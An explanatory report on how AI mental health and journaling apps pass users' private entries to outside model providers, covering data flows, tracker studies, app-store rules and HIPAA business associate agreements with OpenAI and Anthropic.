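# Legal duties when AI health and wellbeing apps send user disclosures to outside model providers

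## How a private message travels from an app to a model provider

Many journaling, therapy and wellbeing apps now answer their users with text from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The company behind the app often pays another company to run the model, and sends that company what the user has typed. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching and found 14 whose privacy policies mention processing by outside AI companies. Only five of the 14 named the companies.

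The app operator is the company that offers the app and decides to send the user's words to an outside model provider. The model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, runs the language model and returns its answer. The operator's software reaches the model through a model API, an interface that takes in text and gives back a reply. Everything the operator submits in one request is called the prompt, and it usually contains much more than the user's latest message. The user has no account with the model provider and may never have heard of it.

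### An invented journaling app

Suppose a woman keeps a journal in an app that answers each entry with a few sentences and a question. One evening she writes that she relapsed on Saturday, that Dr Hale switched her from sertraline to venlafaxine (both antidepressants) the week before, and that she hasn't told Ben.

The app exists in three versions. In version A, the operator sells it directly to consumers in the United States. In version B, an American clinic supplies it to its patients. Woebot and Limbic, two apps studied by Georgiou and colleagues, similarly require an invitation code from a healthcare provider or other organisation. In version C, the operator sells the app to consumers in Germany. All three versions use the same software and send the entry through the same kinds of company.

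### From the phone to the operator's server

When a user taps save, the app encrypts the entry for transit and sends it to the operator's own server. It doesn't go straight to the model provider, mainly because the operator needs to protect its API key, a secret string sent with every request that identifies the operator as a paying customer. Anyone who extracted the key from a phone app could run up charges on the operator's account. In *Best practices for API key safety*, OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep keys out of browsers and mobile apps and to route every request through their own server.

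Georgiou and colleagues traced this first step by typing a marker phrase into the apps and looking for it in the network traffic. In the five apps where they could both enter the phrase and decrypt the traffic, the phrase was sent to the app's own servers. They could not trace it further, because a researcher monitoring a phone sees only where the phone sends data. To learn the rest of the route, outsiders depend largely on what the companies publish. The researchers also found that Rocky, a coaching app, sends the text of each coaching message directly from the phone to an Amazon service that turns it into speech.

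The operator's server decrypts the entry, and the operator normally saves it because the user expects to find it again later. According to its privacy policy (September 2026), the journaling app Rosebud keeps entries in Firestore, a database that Google runs, so a second company hosts each entry before any language model processes it. Rosebud says it doesn't rely on a key that only the user holds because someone who forgot the key would lose the journal.

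### How the prompt grows

A language model called through an API has no access to earlier messages unless someone supplies them again with each request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as "stateless", so the operator's software sends the whole conversation every time. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes its basic requests the same way. Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to store the exchange themselves and select the relevant part for each call, since a long conversation can't be sent whole every time.

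For the invented app, the prompt has four parts. The first is the operator's standing instructions, perhaps to be warm, to ask one question and to give a helpline number if the user mentions self-harm. Anyone who reads those instructions learns that the text comes from a mental health journal. The second is a stored profile, which the operator's software has built from earlier entries. It says that the user is 34, works night shifts as a nurse, stopped drinking in March and lives with Ben. Rosebud has sold features of this kind as "long-term memory" and "personality insights". The third part is the last few weeks of entries, and the fourth is the new entry.

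The new entry on its own doesn't reveal what she relapsed into, but the profile does, along with her job and her partner's first name. If she writes only "slept badly" the following night, the software may send those two words with the relapse, the drug names and everything else it has attached. If the operator resends the full history each turn, the provider receives the first message of a twenty-turn conversation twenty times, and 210 copies of her twenty messages in total (1 + 2 + … + 20). Trimming the history lowers that number. Deleting the entry from the app later can keep it out of new prompts, but it doesn't recall the ones already sent.

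An operator can also leave the conversation history with the provider. Under one OpenAI option, the app sends the new message and a reference to the previous response, and OpenAI retrieves the earlier text from its own storage. The model still processes all the earlier text, and OpenAI bills the operator for it as input. OpenAI saves these responses unless the developer changes a setting.

An app can send a message to a provider without the user's name. Rosebud states that it sends AI providers only the contents of journal entries, without information that identifies the user. But a provider may still be able to tell that many requests come from one person. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that operators attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This string stays the same across a user's requests and is made by hashing, a one-way scrambling, of the username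 or email address. It allows a report of misuse to be traced to one end user.

The text can identify her too. DuckDuckGo's chat service removes metadata such as the IP address before relaying prompts to several model providers. The company argues that nobody can then tell whether a prompt describes the person who typed it. That argument is reasonable for a single question but weaker for a journal, where weeks of first-person entries mention the same doctor, partner and night shifts.

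### Gateways and monitoring tools

Some operators put a gateway between their server and the model API to relay requests to one provider or another and track cost and errors. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells one called AI Gateway. According to Cloudflare's *Logging*, the gateway keeps logs by default, and each log can include the full prompt and reply. A developer can turn the logs off, or keep the cost figures without the text. A developer who leaves the default settings in place may end up with a second copy of the journal in the gateway's logs. The gateway also lengthens the chain of contracts, since Cloudflare lists Anthropic and OpenAI among its own subcontractors for the product.

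Monitoring tools raise the same issue. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a feature that exports records of an operator's API activity to a monitoring service the operator has chosen. That service then holds the records under its own rules on access and deletion. Rosebud uses three outside companies for analytics and error tracking, and states that journal entries never go to them. Whether an app keeps users' entries from such companies depends on how its developers set up error reports.

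### At the model provider

The last leg, to the model provider, is also encrypted, but the encryption ends when the request arrives. OpenAI says a Cloudflare service decrypts requests to its American and European addresses within the chosen region. The provider therefore receives readable text, which it needs because its software splits the text into tokens, chunks of a few letters each, and the model calculates the reply from those. A messaging service like Signal, by contrast, can keep its own servers from reading a message because only the recipient's phone needs to read it.

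Most handling of readable text is automatic, so a person may never read it. But OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (July 2026) includes outside content moderation firms, including TaskUs in the Philippines, and OpenAI may share samples with such firms when its systems flag text as breaking its policies.

The machines may belong to yet another company. The same list names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as suppliers of cloud infrastructure. Anthropic also uses several cloud companies. By default, it may route traffic to selected countries in America, Europe, Asia and Australia, but it stores data in the United States.

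An operator can buy the same model by more than one route, and the route determines who handles the text. If the journaling app calls Claude through Anthropic's own API, Anthropic processes the data, but if it goes through Amazon Bedrock, a marketplace for models on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic names Amazon as the company that does so. Google's cloud offers both arrangements. Rosebud reaches some of its models through Amazon and Google. A user who knows only that an app "uses Claude" therefore cannot tell which company received her entry.

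The reply comes back through the gateway and the operator's server to the phone. It can be as revealing as the user's entry, because a good reply responds to what the user disclosed, in this case the relapse and the new drug. The reply then becomes part of the conversation history and goes back to the provider with the next prompt.

By this point the text may exist in several places, including the model provider's systems. Providers differ in what they store by default and for how long. OpenAI, for example, distinguishes two kinds of stored data. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs to detect misuse, and these may contain prompts and replies. Application state is content that a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation.

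| Where | What may remain | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Entries and replies | Whether the app stores them for offline use |
| Operator's database | Entries, replies, profile | The operator's own deletion rules; often a cloud company hosts it |
| Gateway | Prompts and replies | A setting, on by default at Cloudflare |
| Monitoring service | Records of requests, possibly with text | What the operator exports |
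| Provider's abuse-monitoring log | Prompts, replies, results of automatic checks | On by default at OpenAI; leaving the text out needs OpenAI's approval |
| Provider's application state | Saved conversations, uploaded files | Which features the operator uses |
| Provider's cache | Numbers the model computed from the prompt | Kept briefly to speed up later requests |

### Agent or outsider

Five or more companies may have handled the entry by the time she reads the reply. Lawyers use different terms in each area of law, but they ask much the same question about whether each company acts for the sender or for itself. A typing agency that transcribes a doctor's dictated letters acts for the doctor, while a drug company that buys the letters acts for itself, even if it reads fewer of them. American health privacy law uses the term "business associate" for one kind of agent, and European data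 protection law uses "processor". In wiretap suits, the parties argue over whether a software vendor is a tool of the company that hired it or a third party listening in.

The clearest example of outside involvement in this business is the advertising tracker, or pixel. A pixel is a small piece of code that an app operator places on its website or in its app to report to an advertising company when someone does something the advertiser cares about. OpenAI now has its own pixel. Digiday, a trade publication, reports that when a person clicks an advertisement in ChatGPT and then signs up on the advertiser's site, the pixel reports the sign-up to OpenAI, which then knows that the advertisement worked. According to OpenAI's set-up instructions, the pixel treats the visitor as having consented unless the site sets it otherwise or the pixel finds a stored refusal.

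The same company can process some of an app's data on the operator's instructions and use other data for its own purposes. For example, the journaling app might send entries to OpenAI's model and also advertise in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, which governs personal data sent through the API, requires OpenAI to process the entries on the operator's behalf and instructions and, where US privacy laws apply, not to sell them. For data about sign-ups, OpenAI's *Ad Tools Data Processing Addendum* (August 2026) makes OpenAI an "independent Data Controller", free to use the data for the purposes its advertising terms and the law permit. OpenAI still acts on instructions for some advertising tasks, such as matching an advertiser's customer list against its own users.

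The tracker receives much less than the API. It may record that someone with a certain email address registered for a journal, while the API receives what the user wrote about the relapse, the drugs and Ben. Yet the recipient may use the tracker's less intimate data more freely. OpenAI does bar advertisers from sending it sensitive data through the pixel, and even from using event names that hint at such data. A sign-up event called "alcohol recovery plan" would probably break that rule.

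The term "agent" fits most of what the model provider does with the entry, but OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs to enforce its own usage policies. It reserves the right to keep these logs longer than usual where reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. OpenAI is still processing the entry for the app's operator, but it is also using it for its own purposes. The term is also awkward because OpenAI's standard description of the data in the API contract assumes that no sensitive data will arrive unless a user "includes it unexpectedly", whereas sensitive data are expected in a journal about drinking and depression. Under the same contract, the operator is responsible for giving users any notices and obtaining any consents that the law requires.

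In version A, the operator sends the message to the model provider, whose role must be determined. In version B, the operator acts on behalf of the clinic, so the roles of both the operator and the provider must be determined. The chain in version C resembles the one in version A, but the user's data fall under European rules. OpenAI's contract assigns those data to its Irish subsidiary, which may pass them to affiliates outside Europe under further contractual safeguards.

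## What tests of mental health apps found

Georgiou and colleagues studied where 25 Android apps send their users' words. They watched the traffic leaving the phone, read what the companies had published, and compared the results. They first posted the study in May 2026, and the current version uses data from July and August.

The sample comes from searches of the US Google Play store for terms such as "therapy" and "mental health" and includes only apps with at least 10,000 downloads. It ranges from small apps like Hapday, a life coach, to Replika and Headspace, which each have more than 10 million downloads. The apps include chatbots, journals, meditation apps and services that connect users with human therapists.

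The researchers began with static analysis, examining each app's code without running it. They looked for permissions, such as access to the camera or microphone, and for trackers, pieces of other companies' code that handle analytics, crash reports or advertising. They then ran 20 of the apps on a Samsung phone and recorded the traffic. The other five needed an access code from a clinic, employer or other organisation. The researchers got past the encryption in eight of the 20. For the rest, they could see which servers the app contacted but not what it sent. They typed their marker phrase into 12 of the 20 apps but could read the resulting traffic from only five of those.

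The researchers had two language models answer five yes-or-no questions about each privacy policy, including whether it named an AI provider. Two of the researchers answered the same questions by hand, agreed on 110 of 120 answers, and settled the other ten by rereading the policies. The models' answers differed from the final human answers in seven of 240 cases, none of which concerned AI providers.

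### What the privacy policies disclose

| What the policy says about outside AI companies | Apps |
|---|---|
| Names them | Rosebud (OpenAI, Anthropic, Groq), Stoic (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google), Aura (Anthropic), Yana and Youper (OpenAI) |
| Mentions them only in general terms | BetterUp, Clarity, Hapday, Headspace, Noah, Pi, Replika, Rocky, Wysa |
| Doesn't mention them, though a chatbot is the app's main interface | Ash, Neurofit, Talkie |

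The other eight apps don't mention outside AI either, but a chatbot isn't their main interface. The hand check covered whether a policy names a provider, so the count of five is more reliable than the count of nine that use general terms.

Users need the provider's name to look up how long it keeps prompts, so a disclosure that says only "AI services" isn't enough. European law requires a company to tell users who receives their data, or at least the categories of recipient, while California's privacy law requires only the categories.

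The policies also differ on whether the operator may train models on what users write. Noah, Pi, 7 Cups and Youper say they do. Stoic and Wysa rule it out. BetterUp rules it out for general-purpose models. Replika rules it out for other companies' models but trains its own safety software on anonymised parts of messages. Seven other policies that mention AI, including Rosebud's, don't mention training.

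Disclosure of trackers was worse. The researchers detected 127 trackers across the 25 apps, counting a tracker once for each app that contains it, and the policies named 19 of them. Talkie, an app for role-play with AI characters, contained 21 and named none. Wysa, Youper, Happify and Aura assure new users that their information is "private" or "confidential", yet each contains trackers missing from its policy. Some of this is less alarming because a tracker may only report crashes or may never run. But 14 of the 20 apps that the researchers ran contacted at least one company that sells advertising or measures which advertisement led to an install. The study doesn't establish what each of those companies received.

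### Rocky and Rosebud

Rocky, the coaching app that sends its messages to Amazon to be turned into speech, is the study's clearest case of an undisclosed recipient. The app stores the audio in Amazon's cloud under file names that contain the spoken sentence. Its privacy policy refers to "AI coaching" but mentions neither Amazon nor speech synthesis. The text sent to Amazon appears to be the coach's side of the conversation, but it can still repeat much of what the user disclosed.

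The researchers could see this transfer because Rocky sent the text directly from the phone, using a permanent Amazon access key stored in the app. If the developer had followed the usual security advice and sent the text through its own server, the researchers would have seen only traffic to that server. They notified the developer about the key on 15 November 2026. By 19 November, three of the 25 developers had replied to the study's findings, but Rocky's had not.

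Rosebud makes its model requests from its own servers, so the researchers saw none of them. But the app downloads a list of the models in use, which included Gemma, a Google model. Rosebud's policy named OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq as its AI providers, but not Google.

This is weaker evidence than in the Rocky case. Gemma's presence on the list doesn't prove that Google received a journal entry, because Google publishes the model for anyone to download and another company could be running it. Rosebud could instead run Gemma through Google's cloud, in which case Google might handle entries, but the file doesn't show which is true.

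### What a traffic test misses

For most of the apps, the researchers had no such clue about what happened to data after it went from the phone to the operator's server. So the figure of 14 includes every app whose policy says it uses outside AI, whether or not it actually does. The researchers could not confirm that the five apps naming a provider send it anything.

A regulator would need an operator's contracts, server logs or invoices from model providers to close this gap, because testing more phones can't. Operators are unlikely to hand these over unless somebody can compel them to, but asking sometimes works. The researchers wrote to all 25 developers on 15 November, and three days later Hapday updated its policy to name its AI providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A policy that names no AI company is poor evidence that none is involved, as is a traffic test that finds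 none, so users will probably learn more by writing to the operator.

### Trackers on chatbot websites

Website trackers are easier to study because they run in the user's browser, where a researcher can watch what they send. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026, seven of them for health or emotional support. They typed the same prompts into each site of a given type and searched the outgoing traffic for the text. Trackers received the conversation's title on 21 sites and the prompt word for word on nine.

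Trackers on news sites routinely record the page title, which is a headline. Chatbot sites often generate the page title from what the user has just asked, so the same tracking code collects a summary of a private question. The sites' developers may not have intended this.

The health sites did better than the others. About 3% of their requests to trackers carried a title, a prompt or the user's email address, compared with 24% for education sites and 9% for legal ones. Of the seven health sites, only the companion mode of a service called iAsk appears among those that leaked conversations. It sent Google the title, the user's email address and the test prompt, which described anxiety and trouble sleeping. Seven sites are too few to say much about health chatbots in general, and Bekos and colleagues caution against using their figures that way.

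In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested 20 general chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen shared some information with at least one outside company, and 15 shared the conversation's web address or identifier. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a "session replay" service that lets a site's owner play back what a visitor saw. Using a private mode greatly reduced the tracking on chatbots that offer one.

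Jazlan and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent data with the markings of two analytics companies, Datadog and Statsig, to an address on its own site. They classified this traffic as internal because of that address, but a browser test can't show whether the data then go on to another company.

Other reviews have compared apps' documents without testing what the apps send. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined five of the most popular AI companion apps and concluded that the companies offer few guarantees in their terms and privacy policies. KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* looked at about 45 AI therapy apps in Apple's App Store in March 2026. Several had store labels stating that they didn't track users' identifiable data or share it with advertisers, but the privacy policies on their websites described doing so. Two developers told KFF Health News that their privacy policies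 were wrong and promised to correct them. If they are right, some of the mismatches such reviews find come from careless drafting, and a privacy policy can overstate what an app shares.

### Apple's permission rule

Apple reviews apps before allowing them into its store, so it can require a disclosure before an app reaches any user. It revised its developer rules on 13 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure*. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* now require developers to disclose where they share personal data, "including with third-party AI, and obtain explicit permission before doing so". Apple can remove an app that breaks the rule and expel its developer.

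The change was smaller than it may look. Apple's list of revisions, which 9to5Mac reproduced, describes the new wording as a clarification. The previous version already restricted sharing without permission, according to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*. But a developer might once have considered a model provider part of the app, like a rented server, and the new wording makes that hard to justify.

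The maker of Ash, a mental health chatbot, changed its sign-up process in response. Its co-founder Daniel Reid Cahn told Healthcare Brew, a trade publication, that the company's earlier policy had disclosed outside partners without naming OpenAI or Anthropic. Early in 2026 the company added a notice that names both, along with other partners, as possible recipients of users' messages. The notice states that these partners won't store the conversations or train on them, and asks the user to tick a box. Cahn also said the company has zero-data-retention agreements with its partners, under which providers don't store prompts or replies after answering.

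Yet Ash is one of the three chatbot apps whose privacy policies did not mention outside AI when Georgiou and colleagues collected them that July. Both accounts can be true, since the researchers coded privacy policies and the notice is a separate screen. They also tested Android apps, which Apple's rule doesn't cover. But Ash shows that an app can use outside models without mentioning them in its policy.

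Apple enforces the rule at least sometimes. The developer of Tenkobo, an app that uses Google's Gemini, posted a rejection notice in *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. In the notice, Apple told the developer to explain what data the app sends, identify who receives them and ask permission first. A second developer posted a notice with much the same wording in *App Rejected due to third Party AI Service*. Most of the policies in the Android study would therefore not meet the rule as enforced, because "AI services" doesn't identify who receives the data. Tenkobo's developer complained that the rejections continued after several rounds of changes, and that Apple wouldn't say what was still missing.

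The notice to Tenkobo said that the app "appears to" share data with an AI service. Apple's reviewers examine the app, and nothing suggests that they inspect the operator's server, so an operator that never mentions its model provider may pass review. An operator can also switch providers on its server without submitting a new version of the app. Apple requires developers to confirm that any recipient will give users' data "the same or equal protection", but developers are then vouching for another company's systems. When KFF Health News asked Apple how it enforces its privacy rules, a spokesman sent links to the rules and didn't answer a follow-up.

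Google's *User Data* policy for Android apps similarly makes developers responsible for data they pass on from a server as well as data that leave the phone directly. Google told developers in 2026 that the policy's disclosure and consent requirements also cover outside AI. The policy requires a separate consent screen only where users wouldn't reasonably expect the sharing. The operator of an AI journaling app could argue that its users expect a model to read their entries, though they may not expect the model to belong to another company.

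Google's requirements on deleting accounts are easier to check, and compliance looks patchy. An app that lets people create an account must also let them request the account's deletion from inside the app. Georgiou and colleagues found that eight of 25 apps offered this, based on the deletion methods the apps described. For 15, the only method was to send an email.

Under Apple's rule, a woman who keeps a journal in an iPhone app should see a screen naming the model provider before her first entry leaves the operator's server. If the information on the screen is false, Apple can remove the app, and the operator may face a claim for deceiving its customers. Removing the app wouldn't retrieve entries already sent, and the rule doesn't entitle her to compensation. The rule doesn't apply if she uses the journal through a website.

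## HIPAA and the chain of business associate agreements

HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, regulates only certain organisations, so whether it protects a sentence about a relapse depends on who holds that sentence. Many Americans assume that it protects anything they disclose about their health, which Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The HIPAA Trap (Part 2)* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, describes as a common mistake. In version A of the journaling app, sold directly to consumers by the operator, HIPAA covers nobody in the chain. In version B, supplied by a clinic to its patients, it covers every company that processes the entry, and each needs a contract with the next.

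### Who the law covers

The federal regulation 45 CFR 160.103 defines these HIPAA terms. A covered entity is a health plan, a clearinghouse that converts billing data between formats, or a healthcare provider that transmits health information electronically for purposes such as insurance claims. A business associate is a company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information (PHI) on a covered entity's behalf. PHI is identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care that a covered entity creates or receives, or that a business associate handles for it.

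The operator in version A isn't a health plan, clearinghouse or provider, so it isn't a covered entity. None of its customers is a covered entity, so it can't be a business associate either. OpenAI and Anthropic can't be business associates here because their customer is the operator. The entry therefore isn't protected health information (PHI), even though it names two antidepressants and the doctor who prescribed them.

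An app operator can't opt into HIPAA by signing a business associate agreement (BAA), the contract the law requires before a business associate receives protected health information (PHI). Anthropic's January 2024 agreement applies only "to the extent" that the customer is a covered entity or a business associate, so signing it would do nothing for a consumer app that is neither.

Suppose the woman asks her clinic to send her medication list to the version A app. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, an app that handles records only at the patient's request isn't the clinic's business associate, so the clinic needs no BAA with it. HIPAA still covers the clinic's copy of the list but not the app's. In version B, where the clinic provides the app or the developer built it to handle records on the clinic's behalf, HHS requires a BAA.

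Some arrangements fall between the two. If a therapist recommends the app but never sees anything from it, the arrangement looks more like version A. It looks more like version B when a clinic pays for the subscriptions or reads the entries before appointments. An access code doesn't settle whether HIPAA applies, because employers hand out codes too, and HIPAA doesn't cover a company just for being an employer. Even a therapist who supplies the app may fall outside HIPAA if they take only cash and never bill an insurer electronically.

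### From the clinic to the cloud host

In version B, section 164.502(e) of the same regulations allows the clinic to disclose PHI to the operator only after it obtains "satisfactory assurance" that the operator will safeguard the information. Section 164.504(e) lists what the contract must contain. Sections 164.308(b) and 164.314(a) add matching requirements for electronic records under HIPAA's Security Rule.

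The operator signs the contract with the model provider, because a business associate must impose the same restrictions on any subcontractor that receives PHI. The clinic doesn't need its own contract with the provider. The subcontractor is then a business associate too, and it needs a further agreement with the cloud company whose machines it uses. Chat Data's *Anthropic BAA (Business Associate Agreement) for Claude* shows an example. The company, which sells chatbots, has published its signed agreement with Anthropic and offers its own BAA to healthcare customers who pay at least $95 a month for its general product.

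Buying cloud services through a reseller adds another agreement to the chain. Google Cloud's standard BAA doesn't apply to customers who buy through an unaffiliated reseller. Their agreement with the reseller governs instead, so an operator has to rely on that agreement for its protection.

Business associates have been directly liable to HHS since 2013. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner explains that most of the Security Rule binds them directly, including the duty to assess risks to the electronic PHI they hold and to document how they address those risks. Many of the Privacy Rule's requirements apply to them through the BAA instead. A model provider that mishandles PHI may therefore face both a penalty from HHS and a contract claim from the operator. Patients can complain to HHS, but HIPAA gives them no right to sue.

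A BAA also can't authorise a use that HIPAA would forbid the clinic itself. *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Hart, explains that if the clinic would need a patient's authorisation to disclose information, it therefore needs the same authorisation before sending that information to a vendor.

### How long a breach can take to reach the patient

HIPAA sets a separate deadline for each company. Each must give notice without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach.

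| Who discovers the breach | Role in version B | Whom it must notify |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Subcontractor of the model provider | The model provider |
| Model provider | Subcontractor of the operator | The operator |
| App operator | Business associate of the clinic | The clinic |
| Clinic | Covered entity | Patients and HHS; the media too if more than 500 residents of one state are affected |

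For breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, the clinic can report to HHS once a year, but it must still notify the patients within 60 days.

These periods can run one after another. If the cloud host discovered a breach on 1 January and every company took its full 60 days, the woman would hear about it in late August. Each company would struggle to justify waiting that long, and contracts often set shorter limits. *Before You Put PHI Into Claude* (Spencer, 2026) reports that the agreement Anthropic offered customers in August 2026 had an outer limit of ten business days, and that lawyers for healthcare providers usually push for five or fewer. OpenAI's November 2024 agreement requires a "prompt" report but gives no number of days.

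Spencer's company sells a competing assistant for clinicians, so it benefits if Anthropic's terms look risky, but a number of days is hard to misrepresent. Spencer also notes an exception that helps patients. If regulators treat the vendor as the clinic's agent, the clinic's own deadline runs from the day the vendor discovered the breach.

### A provider that stores nothing

HHS does not treat companies that only transmit PHI, such as the postal service, as business associates. Lawyers call this the "mere conduit" exception. Because model providers offer zero data retention (ZDR), an operator might argue that a provider that keeps nothing only transmits the text, so no BAA is necessary.

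HHS rejected a similar argument for cloud companies in guidance issued in 2016. HHS's *Can a CSP be considered to be a “conduit”*, which uses CSP for cloud service provider, answers "Generally, no". A cloud company that receives electronic PHI to process or store it is a business associate, even if the data are encrypted and the company has no key. Crowell & Moring's *The Office of Civil Rights Issues Demanding HIPAA Guidance* identifies only one other way for a cloud company to avoid being a business associate, which is to handle only data already de-identified under HIPAA's rules.

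Zero data retention (ZDR) gives a model provider some support for claiming HIPAA's conduit exception, but the provider does more than a conduit does. As JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* explains, the exception allows temporary storage incidental to transmission, and a provider with ZDR holds the text only briefly. However, a conduit delivers a message to somebody else, while a model provider computes a new text from the message and returns it to the sender. If the reply discusses the user's relapse, the provider has created PHI as well as received it. And if a company that can't read the data is a business associate, a company that must read it to answer has a weaker claim to be a conduit.

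Providers don't discard everything under zero data retention (ZDR) arrangements. Unlike a postal service, Anthropic runs automated safety checks on the text it receives, and it keeps the results. It may also keep the text itself to comply with the law or combat misuse.

The providers' own contracts also treat zero data retention as an addition to a business associate agreement. In 2024, OpenAI accepted protected health information through its API only from customers who had both. Zero data retention reduces what a later breach could expose, but an operator in version B still needs the agreement.

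The conduit exception covers the internet carrier that takes the encrypted entry from the user's phone to the operator. It doesn't cover a gateway that logs prompts, as Cloudflare's does by default, so the operator also needs a BAA with the gateway company. A gateway with logging turned off is closer to a conduit, but it still handles readable text and measures usage, so an operator would be taking a risk by relying on the exception.

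### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI now lets an operator with an established history of API use accept its standard BAA in the operator's account settings, without negotiating or signing an enterprise contract. The operator can't later switch the BAA off in those settings. OpenAI also warns that accepting it doesn't by itself make an app comply with HIPAA.

OpenAI's customers download the current agreement from their accounts. The November 2024 version is public and shows in detail how the company divides responsibility with its customers, although OpenAI has since changed some of the terms. A separate guide, which is part of the current agreement, sets out the rules as of July 2026.

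The 2024 version of OpenAI's business associate agreement covered protected health information (PHI) sent through the API only where OpenAI had activated zero data retention (ZDR). By January 2026, OpenAI had relaxed this rule to let customers with ZDR, or with a setting that keeps their text out of abuse-monitoring logs, send PHI to any listed service "even if data is retained" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026) now recognises four retention arrangements and lets OpenAI choose among them unless the customer has signed separate terms. Under one arrangement, prompts stay in the abuse-monitoring logs, but OpenAI's staff may review them only if the law requires it.

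OpenAI may store a patient's data even when her clinic's app has a business associate agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists saved conversation threads, uploaded files and fine-tuning, in which a customer trains its own version of a model on its own data.

OpenAI's 2024 agreement lets it use PHI to perform its obligations and exercise its rights under the contract, to manage its own business, and as "otherwise permitted by applicable law". These permissions are broad, but another clause generally forbids uses that would violate the Privacy Rule if the clinic made them. HIPAA lets a BAA permit some use for the vendor's own management, and Anthropic's 2024 agreement contains a similar clause.

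HIPAA generally requires companies to limit the PHI they use or share to the minimum necessary for a task. Holland & Hart give the example of pasting a patient's entire record into a chatbot to draft one letter, which probably exceeds the limit. In the 2024 agreement, OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to limit the PHI it uses, and both parties agree in the same clause that everything the customer sends "is the minimum necessary".

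For the journaling app, that includes the stored profile and the weeks of old entries sent with a message as short as "slept badly". Under the clause, the operator has agreed that OpenAI needed all of it. The agreement doesn't bind HHS, which could still find that the operator sent too much, but the operator would have difficulty blaming OpenAI. Anthropic's 2024 agreement has a similar effect because it lets Anthropic rely on the customer's instructions.

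The operator might reply that the minimum-necessary rule doesn't apply to disclosures for treatment, and that the journal is part of the patient's treatment. But OpenAI's 2024 terms allow only trained people with any necessary licence to use the service or its output for healthcare activities such as the practice of medicine, and the patient reading the replies has no such licence. Whether a few sentences of encouragement count as healthcare is debatable, but the operator would find it awkward to claim that they do when dealing with HHS and deny it when dealing with OpenAI.

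Under HIPAA, the patient may ask the clinic to keep her information away from AI tools. The clinic can usually refuse, according to Holland & Hart, but it must keep any promise it makes. OpenAI's 2024 agreement requires the operator to ensure that neither it nor the clinic has accepted a restriction that may affect OpenAI's use of PHI. The clinic could therefore agree to her request only if the app can work without the model or she stops using the app. She also has a right to copies of her medical record, but if she asks OpenAI for them, it only has to forward the request to the operator.

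The 2024 terms cap OpenAI's total liability under its healthcare addendum at $1 million or three times what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. An operator that spends $200,000 a year could therefore recover at most $1 million. If a breach at OpenAI exposed 50,000 patients, that would be $20 per patient to cover notification letters, legal fees and all other costs.

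The addendum sets no such cap for the customer. It protects both sides from claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, except for breaches of two sections that consist almost entirely of the customer's duties. These limits concern claims between the operator and OpenAI, so they don't reduce any penalty HHS might impose.

The July 2026 guide forbids customers from creating accounts on OpenAI's services for patients, plan members or their families, so a clinic can't give patients logins to its ChatGPT workspace. The ban doesn't rule out version B, because the woman's account is with the app and only the operator's server contacts OpenAI.

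Under another clause in the guide, OpenAI may end the BAA on notice if its automated screening of customers' text indicates "persistent or material violations" of its policies. Version B's operator would then have to stop sending PHI, and patients would no longer receive replies to their journal entries. Entries about overdoses or self-harm could resemble the misuse that the screening looks for, so the operator should ask OpenAI how it handles false alarms.

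### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic also offers a standard BAA that eligible customers can accept online, but those who want different terms must go through its sales team. Spencer reports that agreements from before 2 December 2025 cover only the API, and only with ZDR. Since 1 April 2026, new agreements have also covered a "HIPAA-ready" API that doesn't require ZDR. An operator that signed in 2025 may need a new agreement to use the HIPAA-ready API.

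If the operator's software requests a feature outside the BAA, Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API usually returns an error instead of processing the request. Anthropic blocks its file storage, code execution tool and discounted batch service this way. OpenAI's BAA, by contrast, covers file storage and batches.

The safeguard has gaps. The API accepts requests that include a tool that lets Claude operate a web browser, although that tool isn't covered. An operator that relies on ZDR for its BAA coverage gets no such blocking, so it can use Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages without an error, even though the BAA excludes it. Anthropic warns that "a request that succeeds isn't proof of coverage".

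The BAA's reach also depends on where the operator buys Claude.

| Route to Claude | Does Anthropic's BAA cover it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Yes, in a HIPAA-ready or ZDR account |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Yes, for eligible features |
| Google Cloud, managed by Anthropic | Yes, for eligible features |
| Microsoft Foundry | Yes, with a HIPAA setting on the customer's Azure subscription |
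| Google Cloud, managed by Google | No; the operator must look to Google |
| Amazon Bedrock | No; the operator must look to Amazon |

Two of these routes go through Amazon and two through Google, and Anthropic's agreement covers only one of each pair. A clinic that asks an operator whether it "has a BAA for Claude" should therefore also ask which service the app calls.

Two vendors have described less visible terms in Anthropic's agreement and its accompanying guide. According to Spencer, under the August 2026 text the customer warrants that anything it submits contrary to the guide is not PHI. Steinlin, in *Claude's HIPAA BAA and what it doesn't cover*, says the same provision places such data outside the agreement's definition of PHI. Steinlin's company sells a way to use Claude under a different BAA, but the two accounts agree on the substance.

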